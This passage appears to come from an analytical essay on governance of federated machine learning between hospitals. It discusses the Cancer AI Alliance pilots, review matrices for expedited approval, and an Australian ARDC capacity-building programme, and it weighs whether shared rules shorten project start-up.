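Agreeing on governance rules early should keep partners from arguing over them later. Peltonen and Chomutare drew this lesson from the Nordic-Baltic network, where negotiations slowed the project. Bottomly and colleagues add that hospitals with little understanding of federated learning tend to adopt overly restrictive policies. A clear rating system could give a cautious committee grounds for approving a low-risk project quickly.

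The Cancer AI Alliance offers the most promising example. Its four US cancer centres spent their first year on a shared data model, simpler regulatory procedures, technology and working norms, according to the NVIDIA event programme. They then started eight pilot projects (Fred Hutch, 2026). If all eight use that groundwork, the year of preparation comes to about six and a half weeks per project.

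One of the pilots aims to predict which patients with cancer in their bones need early radiotherapy. Clemens Grassberger, who leads the pilot at Fred Hutch, said that building and testing the model would be relatively simple if the infrastructure worked. But he remained cautious because he had seen many approaches fail over 15 years.

The alliance's experience cannot show how much its governance helped, because the centres also had money and technical support from companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and no comparable group tried the same projects without the preparation. A talk abstract published by NVIDIA (2025) described the alliance's goal of developing cancer models ten times faster through a common data model, Flare and streamlined governance. Fred Hutch's later account does not report any measurement of progress towards that goal.

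Faster results are possible outside hospitals. Five drug companies took under ten weeks to jointly adapt a model that predicts how proteins and drug molecules fit together, according to the NVIDIA programme. But a company that shares the benefit of its laboratory data doesn't need a hospital ethics committee to approve the use of patient records, so the timetable is little evidence of what a medical federation could achieve.

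The opposing argument is that every safeguard takes someone's time. If six hospitals each did both reviews in the matrix, a project would need 12 reviews before training and more afterwards. A small hospital might have no AI governance committee at all. Bottomly and colleagues assume that robust governance is already in place, but acknowledge that it varies widely even among academic medical centres. They suggest that the most experienced site could lead a central AI governance review. Each hospital would still need its own security review, so the total would fall from 12 to seven, and the best-resourced institution would gain more control over which projects go ahead.

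The expedited route also excludes models that directly affect diagnosis or treatment, because their effect on care counts as high risk. The matrix may therefore help hospitals train more research models without bringing any of them closer to routine clinical use. Strict review of clinical models is reasonable because mistakes can hurt people, but it is unlikely to be quick.

Both arguments can hold in different settings. Governance rules should save time from the second project onward if partners agree on them once and reuse them, but they add work if each project has to renegotiate them. The eight pilots fit this explanation, but it remains untested. Testing it would require recording how many days each hospital took to approve a project, how many staff hours the approval took, and which hospitals refused, before and after the partners adopted shared rules.

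An Australian project could do this. *Frontier Federated Machine Learning Capacity Building for Australia*, from the Australian Research Data Commons (ARDC), describes a programme that runs from June 2025 to June 2027 with about A$1.2 million in ARDC funding. The programme includes the network behind Eden and colleagues' review, and is intended to produce risk templates and governance frameworks in consultation with hospitals, ethics committees and the public. One partner, the Queensland research computing organisation QCIF, lists shorter project start-up times as a goal. To show that the templates shorten start-up, the partners would need to record how long it takes without them.
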